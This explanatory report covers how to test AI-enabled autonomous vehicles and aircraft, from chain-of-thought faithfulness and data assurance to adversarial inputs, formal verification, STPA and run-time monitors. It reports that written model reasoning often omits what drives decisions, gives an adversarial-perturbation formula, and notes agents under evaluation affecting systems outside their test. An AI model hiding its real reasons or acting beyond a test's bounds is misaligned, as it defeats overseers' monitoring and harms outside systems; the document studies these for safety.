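Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Testers can read this text for an explanation of the system's behavior, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that it explains a decision only if the written steps affect the conclusion. In the paper's hypothetical example, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies him as a static sign, while the written reasoning reports no obstacles. Engineers relying on that reasoning would look for a detection failure when the fault was in classification.

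Researchers can measure how faithfully a model explains its answers by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that a particular answer is correct. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues on reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length. The rate at which these models mentioned the hint was often below 20 per cent. They may still be more faithful than ordinary language models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful, though it used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions.

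Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four: asking for the answer without any reasoning, inserting a mistake into the reasoning, rewording it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same after testers insert a mistake, the model may not have relied on that step, or it may have corrected the mistake without showing the correction.

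The faithfulness of written reasoning depends partly on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and a 2026 finding that models often continue writing long after they have settled on an answer. Testers may therefore learn more from a long plan that an agent could not have worked out without writing it down than from a paragraph attached to a quick decision.

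Testers can also check the stated reason by experiment. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors given as decisive in the model's explanation and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Suppose the supply vehicle reports that it slowed because a pedestrian was looking at her phone. Testers can repeat the encounter with her looking at the road. If the vehicle slows just as much, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

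These measurements come from language models answering written questions, and they may not hold for vehicles and robots. A vision-language-action system turns camera images and written instructions into movements, and some versions write down their reasoning first. The images can influence the steering without passing through that written reasoning. Testers could keep the images the same and change the reasoning from "the road is clear" to "there is a pedestrian ahead". If the steering and braking stay the same, the written reasoning has little control over them and is a poor guide to why the system acted as it did.

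In 2018, Haugh and colleagues considered self-reporting systems promising, but expected that testers would still need to measure the systems' internal states to check whether the reports were true.

### Access to the decision software

Software can also be opaque because its developer will not let anyone look inside. Porter and colleagues reported in 2020 that the programmes they had encountered refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions and, to protect their algorithms, refused to let testers instrument the systems. Testers therefore could not obtain a decision model from either the design or data, even where the developer understood the software.

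The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber supplied its records and a playback of the sensor data. Federal accident investigators can legally compel a company to hand over evidence, but an army's testers generally depend on what the contract requires the company to supply.

Porter and colleagues want the government to acquire rights to the decision software, the learning process and the data that a system produces. They argue that without a decision model, the government must either test exhaustively, which is impossible, or accept an unknown risk to its soldiers. They concede that developers have good commercial reasons to resist, and that the Department of Defense has usually lost this argument. A company might also raise its price or decline to bid. The government has the most leverage before it signs the contract, and recording equipment is easier to include in a design than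 to add later.

Testers might more easily obtain a narrower right, under which the developer keeps its source code secret but lets them feed in artificial inputs and read the information that passes between the stages. In Uber's case, that information would have included the changing classifications, the predicted paths and the planned actions. Testers could have seen the predicted path reset each time the classification changed, but they would have needed the design documents or further trials to confirm the rule behind it.

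## How is a component tested when its behaviour comes from data?

Uber's software reset a pedestrian's predicted path because a programmer had written a rule to do so, and a tester with the design documents could have read that rule. Perception software usually includes a learned component, which consists of thousands or millions of numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the component's outputs match a set of labelled examples, so even a tester with full access to the weights will find no written rule for recognising pedestrians.

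The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI made of hand-written rules as "just software", to which standard tests apply. It is harder to generalise from particular tests of a learned model, because small changes in the input can change the output and because the output depends on the training data in complex ways.

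### From requirement to code to test

Aviation has some of the strictest rules for conventional software. Manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard under which engineers link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew when it is below 500 feet with the wheels up. A line of code compares the altitude with 500 and checks the position of the wheels. An auditor can trace the requirement to that line and its tests, or trace the line back to the requirement. Engineers also measure code coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. If the tests never reach a line, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

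The standard requires more evidence when a failure would do more harm. Its levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. At level A, testers have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The wheel warning needs three tests for this: low with the wheels up, low with the wheels down, and high with the wheels up.

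This procedure does not work for a pedestrian detector. Its code only multiplies and adds, and a single image may execute every line, so full code coverage means almost nothing. The weights distinguish a good detector from a bad one, and no weight corresponds to a requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, similarly states that engineers can trace source code to functional requirements but cannot directly trace a design that the machine developed.

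The training data act as part of a learned component's specification. Nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers collect images and have people draw boxes around the pedestrians. The network learns from those boxes what counts as a pedestrian. If the labellers leave out people in wheelchairs, the network may learn to treat them as background, even though the written requirement is to detect pedestrians. Testers therefore have to check the data as they would check a requirement.

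### Learning assurance in aviation

According to Aviation Today (2021), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also argued early on that assurance should shift to the data and the learning process, an approach it called learning assurance. The agency saw the main difficulty as guaranteeing adequate performance on data the system had not seen.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with one side running down from requirements to code and the other running back up through tests. EASA's March 2024 concept paper extends the V into a W. The added steps cover specifying, collecting and labelling the data, training the model, and verifying it on separate data. Engineers then convert the model into the version that will run on the aircraft and verify it again, because compressing a network to fit a small computer can change its outputs.

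Neither the regulations nor the industry standard was finished at the start of December 2026. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and a second proposal will apply the rules to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft third issue of the concept paper. It adds advanced automation, including operations with no human user present, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

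The industry standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments on it and hoped to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The draft presented in 2025 was also narrow, applying only to models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. Level C covers failures that would reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload, and perhaps injure someone. Failures likely to kill people belong to levels A and B. A detector that a driverless vehicle needs to avoid hitting people would probably fall outside the standard, unless another safeguard made its failures less dangerous. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes similar limits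 in its own proposal, restricting how critical AI systems may be at first and excluding any that keep learning in service. Regulators thus have a fairly detailed process for learned components, but do not yet trust it for functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

### Checking the data

EASA calls a data set complete if it includes every kind of situation in the operating envelope, and representative if it includes those situations in the right proportions.

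To check completeness, engineers can divide the envelope into cells and count the examples in each. With five levels of light, four kinds of weather, three road surfaces and six distances, the supply vehicle's envelope has 360 cells, and any empty cell is a combination of conditions missing from the data. The check cannot reveal gaps involving factors left off the list. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents a method for drawing up such lists. When applied to a collision-avoidance system, the method produced a more detailed envelope than others had defined for the same use.

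Engineers can check whether a data set is representative by using standard statistical tests to compare its distribution of altitude, time of day or image brightness with what they expect in service. EASA warns that such checks may be too shallow for images, because nobody can codify every possible background. It also concedes that judging whether the data are complete takes extensive expert work in each case.

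The two properties can conflict. If one journey in a hundred takes place in snow and one image in fifty contains a pedestrian, a representative set of 100,000 images has only about 20 images of pedestrians in snow, too few to learn from or test on. Engineers can collect more snow images, but they have to score the component's performance in snow separately and weight the result by how common snow is.

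Labels need checking too. In 2020 Brad Dwyer, a founder of the software company Roboflow, went through 15,000 images in a public data set for driverless cars and found problems in a third of them, including hundreds of unlabelled pedestrians. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used collections. Errors in a test set are a particular problem because a detector that repeats the labellers' mistake is scored as correct.

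Finally, the test data have to be independent of the training data. EASA requires three separate sets. Engineers train the network on the first, use the second to choose between versions, and keep the third for the test. The second is called the validation set, but "validation" here does not mean checking that a system does what its users need.

Leakage occurs when information from the test set influences training. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 300 nearly identical pictures of a woman at the roadside in ten seconds. If engineers assign frames to the training and test sets at random, the network will train on some of these pictures and be tested on others, so its test score will partly measure memory. Assigning whole journeys, or better still whole towns, to one set prevents this. In a 2023 review, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted 294 papers across 17 fields that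 leakage had affected, often making the results far too optimistic. Leakage can also happen gradually. If a team tries fifty versions on the same test set and keeps the best, it has used that set to make a choice, so the winning score is likely to be too high.

### What an average score hides

A miss rate that looks acceptable overall can be much higher for one group. Suppose a detector misses 100 of the 10,000 pedestrians in its test set, a rate of 1 per cent. If 100 of the pedestrians use wheelchairs and the detector misses 40 of them, the rate is 40 per cent for wheelchair users and 0.6 per cent for everyone else. Testers can find this difference only if somebody has recorded which pedestrians use wheelchairs.

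Small groups also give weak evidence. If the set contains ten wheelchair users and the detector finds them all, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate for that group is still 26 per cent. Also dividing the results by light, distance and clothing soon leaves groups with one person or none, which is the problem of combinations again.

Testing a component separately under different conditions can produce unexpected results. In January 2025, IIHS published trials of automatic braking in three ordinary cars, using a dummy that crossed the road in the dark. The Subaru avoided the dummy in every run but one, while the Honda hit it in 84 per cent of runs and the Mazda in 88 per cent. The Honda and the Mazda did badly when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing, which help human drivers see them. Tests with a dummy in ordinary clothes would not have revealed this.

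All of this assumes that the test data come from the same source as the data in service. Any difference between the two is called distribution shift, and even a slight one can reduce accuracy. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set. The models that did better on the old set mostly did better on the new one too, so the old scores were still useful for comparing models but were poor predictions of their accuracy on new photographs.

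Testers can introduce shifts deliberately by holding back all the data from one region, season or camera during training and using it only for the test. They can also blur and darken ordinary images by increasing amounts to find where performance collapses. For the supply vehicle, a score from a country absent from the training data is better evidence of how it will perform in the next deployment than a score from more of the same roads. That score still covers only one shift, and the next country may differ in another way.

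### Noticing the unfamiliar

A component that could recognise unfamiliar inputs would let the vehicle slow down or call for help. In its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to write requirements for detecting such inputs, and describes a simple test for a program that detects them. The program estimates the probability that data is familiar, which should be high for data from inside the intended conditions and low for data from outside them. Nobody has to label what the images show, so the test takes little work.

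A network's confidence is a poor guide to whether an image resembles its training data, because networks can be very confident about images unlike any they were trained on. More elaborate methods have also failed unexpectedly. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the animal and vehicle photographs.

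A program that does well in tests can also raise too many false alarms to be usable on the road. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. At 30 frames a second, it would raise 5,400 false alarms an hour. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the vehicle reacts, but this delays the reaction. The test results also depend on which unfamiliar images the testers chose, so success on pictures of camels is little evidence that the program would detect a flooded road.

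### Inputs designed to mislead

An opponent can look for the inputs that a network handles worst. Manino (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, states the weakness formally. For an image x and a small number ε, there may be another image x′ such that

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ f(x′)

No value in the second image differs from the first by more than ε, yet the network f gives a different answer. A person may see no difference at all. One simple way to find x′ is to calculate, for each value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and then move every value by ε in the harmful direction:

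x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here y is the correct label, L measures the error, and ∇ₓ L is the rate of change of L with respect to each value in the image.

An attacker rarely controls every pixel that a vehicle's camera records, but can change the objects in front of it. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier misclassified it as a particular speed-limit sign in 84.8 per cent of the frames. The result shows that such changes can still cause errors at different distances and angles. It does not show that a complete vehicle would have failed to stop, because the classifier was a small research network with no map or planner.

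If such attacks fail, others may still succeed. Also in 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient in the formula above hard to calculate. The three researchers adapted their attacks to each of the seven, and overcame six completely and one partly. An army therefore needs testers who will attack the particular system and have time to adapt to its defences.

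### Testing without the right answer

Scoring a detector requires an oracle, which is a source of correct answers to compare with the detector's output. For the wheel warning, the oracle is the requirement. For a pedestrian detector, it is usually a person who labels each image, and an hour of video from one camera at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 images. Testers call the lack of an affordable or reliable oracle the oracle problem.

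Metamorphic testing, which the computer scientist T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, gets around part of it. Testers check how two outputs should relate to each other, without knowing whether either is correct. Adding light rain to an image should not remove a pedestrian. If D(x) is the set of people that the detector finds in image x, and r(x) is the same image with light rain, the relation is

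D(x) ⊆ D(r(x))

Everyone whom the detector found in the dry image should still be there in the wet one, allowing for small differences in position.

Suppose testers run a detector on 10,000 unlabelled images, and it finds somebody in 6,000 of them. They add rain to the images and run the detector again. In 90 images, it no longer finds a person it found before. Each of those cases contains a mistake, because either the first detection was false or the detector missed a real person the second time. The testers have to look at 90 images instead of labelling 10,000.

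In the 2019 paper *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun applied the idea to Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo used laser-scanner data to detect obstacles within a defined region around the road. Zhou and Sun added random points outside that region, which should not have made any obstacle inside it disappear. Obstacles went missing in 27 of 1,000 trials with ten extra points, and in 335 with a thousand extra points, which is still a tiny part of a scan.

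A useless detector can satisfy the relation, because missing a pedestrian in both images counts as a pass. Testers also have to choose relations that are true. Heavy rain can hide a distant person from any camera, so failing to detect that person may not be a fault. And if the network responds differently to artificial rain than to real rain, the test has the same weakness as any simulation. Metamorphic tests can find faults with little effort, but the share of relations a detector satisfies does not measure its accuracy.

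### Counting neurons

Ordinary code coverage reveals little about a network, so researchers looked for a replacement. In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore*. A neuron is a small unit in the network that adds up weighted inputs and produces a number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose number rises above a chosen threshold for at least one input in the test set. The hope was that an inactive neuron, like an unexecuted line of code, would indicate untested behaviour.

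High neuron coverage is easy to get. If each neuron responds to a tenth of all images, fifty images chosen at random will cover about 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent, of the neurons, but fifty images are too few to justify putting a vehicle on the road. Neuron coverage is also only loosely analogous to code coverage. A line of code often has a purpose of its own, whereas a network's behaviour comes from combinations of neurons, so covering each neuron separately leaves nearly all the combinations untested.

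Experiments confirmed the doubts about neuron coverage. In 2019 Zenan Li and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the coverage of a set of natural images and the number of misclassified images in it. The following year, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test sets to increase neuron coverage. These sets exposed fewer faults, contained images that looked less natural, and produced a narrower range of outputs. Other researchers have proposed finer measures, such as dividing each neuron's range into bands and counting the bands that the tests reach. But even 99 per cent neuron coverage is not a good reason to believe that a detector works.

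### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification uses proof instead of testing a sample of inputs. A verifier takes a neural network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, then searches for a proof that the condition holds for every input in the range, or for a counterexample.

A toy network shows how this works. It has one input, x, between 0 and 2, and two neurons, each of which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative:

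a = max(0, x), b = max(0, x − 1), output = a − b

The task is to prove that the output is never negative. The verifier first computes the range of each neuron. Since a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, the output must lie between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose, because they allow a to be at its lowest while b is at its highest, which cannot happen for any single x.

The verifier therefore splits the range. For x from 0 to 1, b is 0 and a lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at least 0. For x from 1 to 2, a is at least 1 and b is at most 1, so the output is again at least 0. Together, the two cases prove the property for all of the infinitely many inputs.

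Larger networks need many more splits. Each neuron of this kind can be on or off, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 91 digits. Modern verifiers handle this by calculating much tighter ranges, which let them rule out huge groups of patterns at once.

Developers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN, from a team based at the University of Illinois, came first of seven, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer lost 150, because a verifier that sometimes reports false statements as proven is worse than none. The 25 sets of problems included the following.

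| Network | Weights | Numbers in each input | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | 6 | The drone remains stable throughout a stated region |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Scores for the possible manoeuvres stay within limits, for instance when the other aircraft is distant and much slower |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Among other properties, the estimate stays stable when 2 to 16 readings change by 5 to 40 per cent |
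| Two small image classifiers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The answer stays the same if every value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | The answer stays the same after slight changes to between one value and all of them |

University groups, an aerospace company and some of the verifiers' developers proposed these problems. Verifiers do not solve all of them within the time limit. The next round of VNN-COMP was scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon.

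The properties lower in the table are less informative about safety, even though the networks are larger. A collision-avoidance network has a few inputs, such as distance and speed, so engineers can state in numbers what it should do across a whole region of the sky. Such proofs are becoming routine engineering, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example for users of the company's commercial software.

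Proving that a detector recognises pedestrians would require a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, and a learned detector would be unnecessary if such a definition existed. Researchers instead prove that a network's answer does not change for images near a particular one. For the small classifiers in the table, up to 3³⁰⁷² images can count as near, far more than anyone could test. But these images all look the same to a person, and the proof does not cover the picture if the camera moves slightly. The two classifiers were correct on only 60 per cent of ordinary images, so a network can be provably stable around one image and often wrong about others.

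One way to state a more useful property is to attach an image generator to the network being tested. Kaulen and colleagues describe a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. Its developers joined it to a second network, which generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then prove a property for every position in a range. The proof covers only the images the generator can produce, so it depends on another learned component.

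Formal verification therefore gives the strongest evidence for small networks with meaningful inputs, and designers can use this by giving some decisions to such networks. For example, if one network finds the pedestrian and a separate, smaller one decides how hard to brake, engineers may be able to prove that the second always brakes hard enough for the distance it receives. They still need to test whether that distance is correct.

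### From component scores to the system

Suppose the supply vehicle's detector still misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of frames. The planner can handle one or two missed frames in a row, but it loses track of her after three. How often will the detector miss three in a row?

If misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But misses are seldom independent, because consecutive frames show the same person in the same light. Suppose instead that the detector finds 99 per cent of people in every frame and never finds the other 1 per cent, perhaps because they are carrying large bundles that hide their outline. It still misses 1 per cent of frames, but the probability of three misses in a row is one in a hundred. The component score is the same in both cases, but the failure that affects the planner, three misses in a row, is 10,000 times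 as likely in the second.

Less extreme cases are also bad. If the detector misses the people with bundles in half of their frames and everyone else in about 0.5 per cent, the average is again 1 per cent. The probability of three misses in a row is now about 0.01 × 0.5³, or one in 800. In general, if q is the miss rate for a particular person, the detector's score gives the average of q, while the planner's risk depends on the average of q³. A few people with a high q hardly change the first average but can account for most of the second.

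The same reasoning applies to adding sensors. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000. Their errors are not independent if, for example, thick fog makes both fail together.

Component scores can also understate how well the whole system performs. Missing a pedestrian at 80 metres may not matter if the detector finds them at 70, and a planner that slows down for any large object does not need the right label. This is another reason to test the detector and the planner together as well as separately. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. Its engineers verified both the networks that interpret its sonar and parts of the complete control loop.

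Testers can learn more from the same recordings by counting encounters instead of frames. A set of 100,000 frames may show only 1,000 people, each for 100 frames. If the detector never loses anyone for three frames in a row, the upper bound on the rate of such losses is three divided by the number of people, or 3 in 1,000. Dividing by the number of frames would give 3 in 100,000, which is too low because the frames are much further from being independent trials than the people are.

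## How can a system be tested when its errors may cause harm?

Testers can run recorded images through a pedestrian detector without endangering anyone. Eventually, though, they have to test it while it is connected to the brakes and steering of a moving, loaded lorry, where its errors could injure people. Participants at a 2022 workshop on testing autonomous systems ranked safety as the most critical challenge, according to the Department of Defense.

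### What changes without a driver

A lorry driver supplies common sense and is also a separate layer of safety, because a fault in the lorry's electronics doesn't usually affect her judgement. Remote supervision only partly replaces her. Sparrow and colleagues warn that a machine may make some decisions too quickly, or too far away, for anyone to supervise them properly.

The trial also becomes more dangerous because unfinished software is driving. The department accepts that testing may have to begin before anyone fully understands the risks. Testers need evidence of safety to get permission for a trial, but much of that evidence comes from trials. Software agents can also cause harm during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under evaluation had affected systems outside the test. Testers therefore have to check the barriers around such a test before they start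 it.

Identical copies of a machine can also fail together. Suppose a storm floods a road that 50 lorries have to use, and each human driver has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging the water and driving in. If the drivers decide independently, the army loses half a lorry on average, and the chance of losing ten or more is below one in ten billion. Now suppose the lorries drive themselves, and there is a 1 per cent chance that their shared software misjudges this kind of water. The average loss is the same, but it now comes entirely from a 1 per cent chance of losing all 50.

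Real fleets fall between these extremes, because human drivers share training and two copies of a program never receive exactly the same images. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 gave a mild example. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights, and the company reported that the surge of requests caused delays and added to the congestion. A test of one car at one dark junction would not have revealed that problem. An advantage of shared software is that a single correction can repair every copy.

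### When one error outweighs many successes

A hazard is asymmetric when a rare error does far more harm than a routine success does good. Suppose the army values each delivery at one unit and counts a death as a loss of a million. One death in a million deliveries would then cancel their entire benefit. If the vehicle completes 1,000 trial deliveries without killing anyone, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate of fatal accidents is about 3 in 1,000. The trial has produced a gain of 1,000 units, but the testers still can't rule out an average loss of 3,000 units per future delivery.

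People will disagree about how much weight to give a death, but if that weight is high enough, an average score such as the share of deliveries that arrive on time is a poor measure of a delivery vehicle that could kill someone. According to Sparrow and colleagues, the usual condition for accepting a system is that worse outcomes must be rarer, and the worst must be rare enough to justify the risk. Trials alone can't establish such low rates, so testers have to work out in advance how a serious accident could happen and then test those possibilities.

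### Looking for unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one way to do this before anyone drives the vehicle. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a control problem. Analysts ask which commands, or missing commands, could put the system in a dangerous state, and why a person or machine might give or omit them.

They begin with the losses they want to prevent. For the supply vehicle, these might be injury to a person, destruction of the cargo, and failure to deliver it. They then identify the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as the vehicle moving towards a person when it can no longer stop in time, or standing where other traffic can't avoid it. They turn each hazard into a constraint, for example that the vehicle must always be able to stop before it reaches a person.

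Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. A commander gives the remote operator a destination. The operator can start, pause or guide the vehicle, and receives its position and camera pictures. The driving software commands the brakes and steering, and receives speed and sensor readings. During a trial, a safety officer can also stop the vehicle with a button. The analysts can already find weaknesses in this diagram. For example, if the cameras don't show the ground just in front of the bumper, the operator can order the vehicle to set off without knowing whether someone is kneeling there.

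The analysts then consider four ways each command could be unsafe. For every unsafe command, they look for causal scenarios, which are plausible accounts of how it could happen. They base tests on these scenarios. The table shows these steps for the command to brake.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Causal scenario | Resulting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The vehicle doesn't brake for a person in its path | The software has begun handing over to the operator, who believes that it is still driving | Put a dummy in the road halfway through a handover |
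| Giving it causes danger | The vehicle brakes hard with another lorry close behind | The software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and has no information about following traffic | Drive over strong shadows with a soft, towed target behind |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The vehicle brakes too late to stop | Soldiers have loaded it, but the software still uses the stopping distance of an empty vehicle | Change the load between runs without restarting the software |
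| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The vehicle releases its brakes while a person is still in front | She has bent down out of view, and the software has deleted her from its world model | Lower a dummy out of view while the vehicle waits |

Engineers have traditionally looked for hazards by analysing component failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, they consider how each part of a machine could break and trace the consequences. They would find that a leaking brake line or a dead radio could cause an accident. They could easily miss the accident in the first row, where the fault lies in the rules for handing over control. The radio, brakes and software all work as intended, and the operator follows her instructions. Several of the decisions that contributed to the Uber death were faults of this kind, because parts of the car did what their designers had specified.

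The Department of Defense cites a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas as evidence for the method. A team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before its flight tests. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. For instance, the protection meant to keep the aircraft within its limits was inadequate, some instructions for passing control between the software and a person were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make that transition safe might have been dangerous.

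This was a single case with nothing to compare it with. A second review by experts would probably have found something whatever method they used, and nobody knows how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident. In 2017, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) on the same collision-avoidance system for cars. The results were broadly similar, although STPA found more software errors and FMEA found more component failures. Together, these studies suggest that STPA adds useful findings about software and its interactions, so testers have good reason to use it alongside component analysis.

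STPA also doesn't estimate how likely or severe an accident is, and the department warns that the quality of the results depends heavily on the people doing the analysis. The analysts can't prove that their list of scenarios is complete, so a vehicle under test still needs protection against errors that nobody has predicted.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance provides some of that protection while the vehicle is moving. Engineers have used the idea since the 1990s, when Lui Sha and colleagues developed a version called the Simplex architecture. The complex software under test, called the untrusted controller, drives most of the time. A monitor repeatedly checks how close the vehicle is to danger, and a switching rule determines when control passes to the fallback, a simpler controller that brings the vehicle to safety.

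Suppose the supply vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour, towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, but 0.3 seconds pass between the decision to switch and the start of braking. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking rate, the vehicle needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.3 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 4.5 + 22.5 = 27 metres

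The fallback must therefore engage at least 27 metres from the obstacle. Farther away, the untrusted controller may still swerve, slow down or do nothing. If braking starts any closer, these brakes cannot stop the vehicle before it hits the obstacle, whichever controller applies them.

This argument doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works. The controller could be a neural network that nobody understands, and it could change every day. Engineers only have to verify the monitor, the switching rule and the fallback, which are small enough for thorough testing and sometimes for formal proof. Testers can also check these parts without waiting for the network to make a mistake. They can feed the vehicle a false command to accelerate towards a foam block, at various speeds and loads, and measure where it stops. The department adds that this protection lets testers try more aggressive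 experiments, and recover the vehicle and continue after a failure.

In practice, 27 metres isn't quite enough. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle can travel another 1.5 metres between checks. The calculation also assumes a constant speed during the delay. If the untrusted controller is accelerating at 2 metres per second squared when the monitor intervenes, the vehicle reaches 15.6 metres per second before the brakes take hold, and the distance rises to 28.9 metres. Wet gravel adds much more, because if the brakes can achieve only 3 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 42 metres.

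The correct boundary therefore depends on speed, load, slope, road surface and the movement of other people. The department calls defining this boundary and checking it in real time a significant challenge. Engineers could set the boundary for the worst case, but a vehicle that stopped 42 metres from every obstacle on a dry road could not get through a village. Testers would also learn little, because the fallback would take over before they could see what the untrusted controller would do.

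The same arithmetic helps testers decide how far to keep people from a trial. If the radio link fails and the vehicle brakes after two seconds without a signal from the control station, it can travel 30 metres before braking and 27 metres more before it stops. Anyone within 57 metres of its possible path could be in danger, even if every safety device works.

### When the monitor is wrong

A monitor can only react to what its sensors detect. If it uses the same camera software as the untrusted controller, and that software misses a pedestrian, the monitor will treat the road as clear. Engineers can give the monitor a separate sensor, such as a radar that measures the distance to any solid object without classifying it. This helps less when heavy rain affects both sensors.

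They can also make the monitor treat missing information as a danger. If fog limits reliable detection to 20 metres, the vehicle must be able to stop within 20 metres. With the same brakes and delay, its highest safe speed is the solution of 0.3v + v²/10 = 20, or about 12.7 metres per second. The monitor would then slow the vehicle down before any obstacle appeared. This works only if the monitor can detect the fog, which also needs testing.

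A monitor can also raise false alarms. At ten checks a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, the vehicle brakes needlessly 3.6 times an hour, and each time a lorry behind might hit it. Waiting for three alarms in a row would add at least 0.2 seconds, or 3 metres of travel, to the response, and would do little to prevent errors that persist, such as a reflection that lasts for a second. Uber's designers faced the same trade-off when they programmed the one-second pause before emergency braking.

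Testers should count every intervention as a separate test result. If the fallback has to take over ten times on one journey, the absence of a crash is not evidence that the untrusted controller drives well. The monitor and the fallback are also additional software, so they can introduce faults of their own. The department says safety is harder to achieve when developers add safety monitors late instead of designing them in from the start.

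Some machines also have no safe way to stop. A lorry can usually stop safely, though not on a railway crossing or under enemy fire, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying. Since 2014, many of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried a system that continually predicts whether an automatic roll and climb would still clear the ground. It takes over at the last moment and then gives control back to the pilot. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot to take control back, so its fallback might have to climb, circle, fly to an airfield and land, and it has to begin while there is enough fuel to do so. A fallback that does all this is no longer a simple controller, so the engineers lose part of the advantage of using a simple one.

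### Increasing the risk in stages

Testers can also limit harm by having early mistakes happen where they do little damage. One way is to fly the decision software on a series of stand-in aircraft, called surrogate platforms, before the final one. The department suggests that the first could be as simple as a remote-controlled foam hobby aircraft. Surrogates have well-understood handling and instruments, so testers can concentrate on the new software.

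The best-known series of such tests used as its surrogate the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft. AI agents first flew it in December 2022 in a DARPA programme. By September 2023, the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month, the X-62A flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

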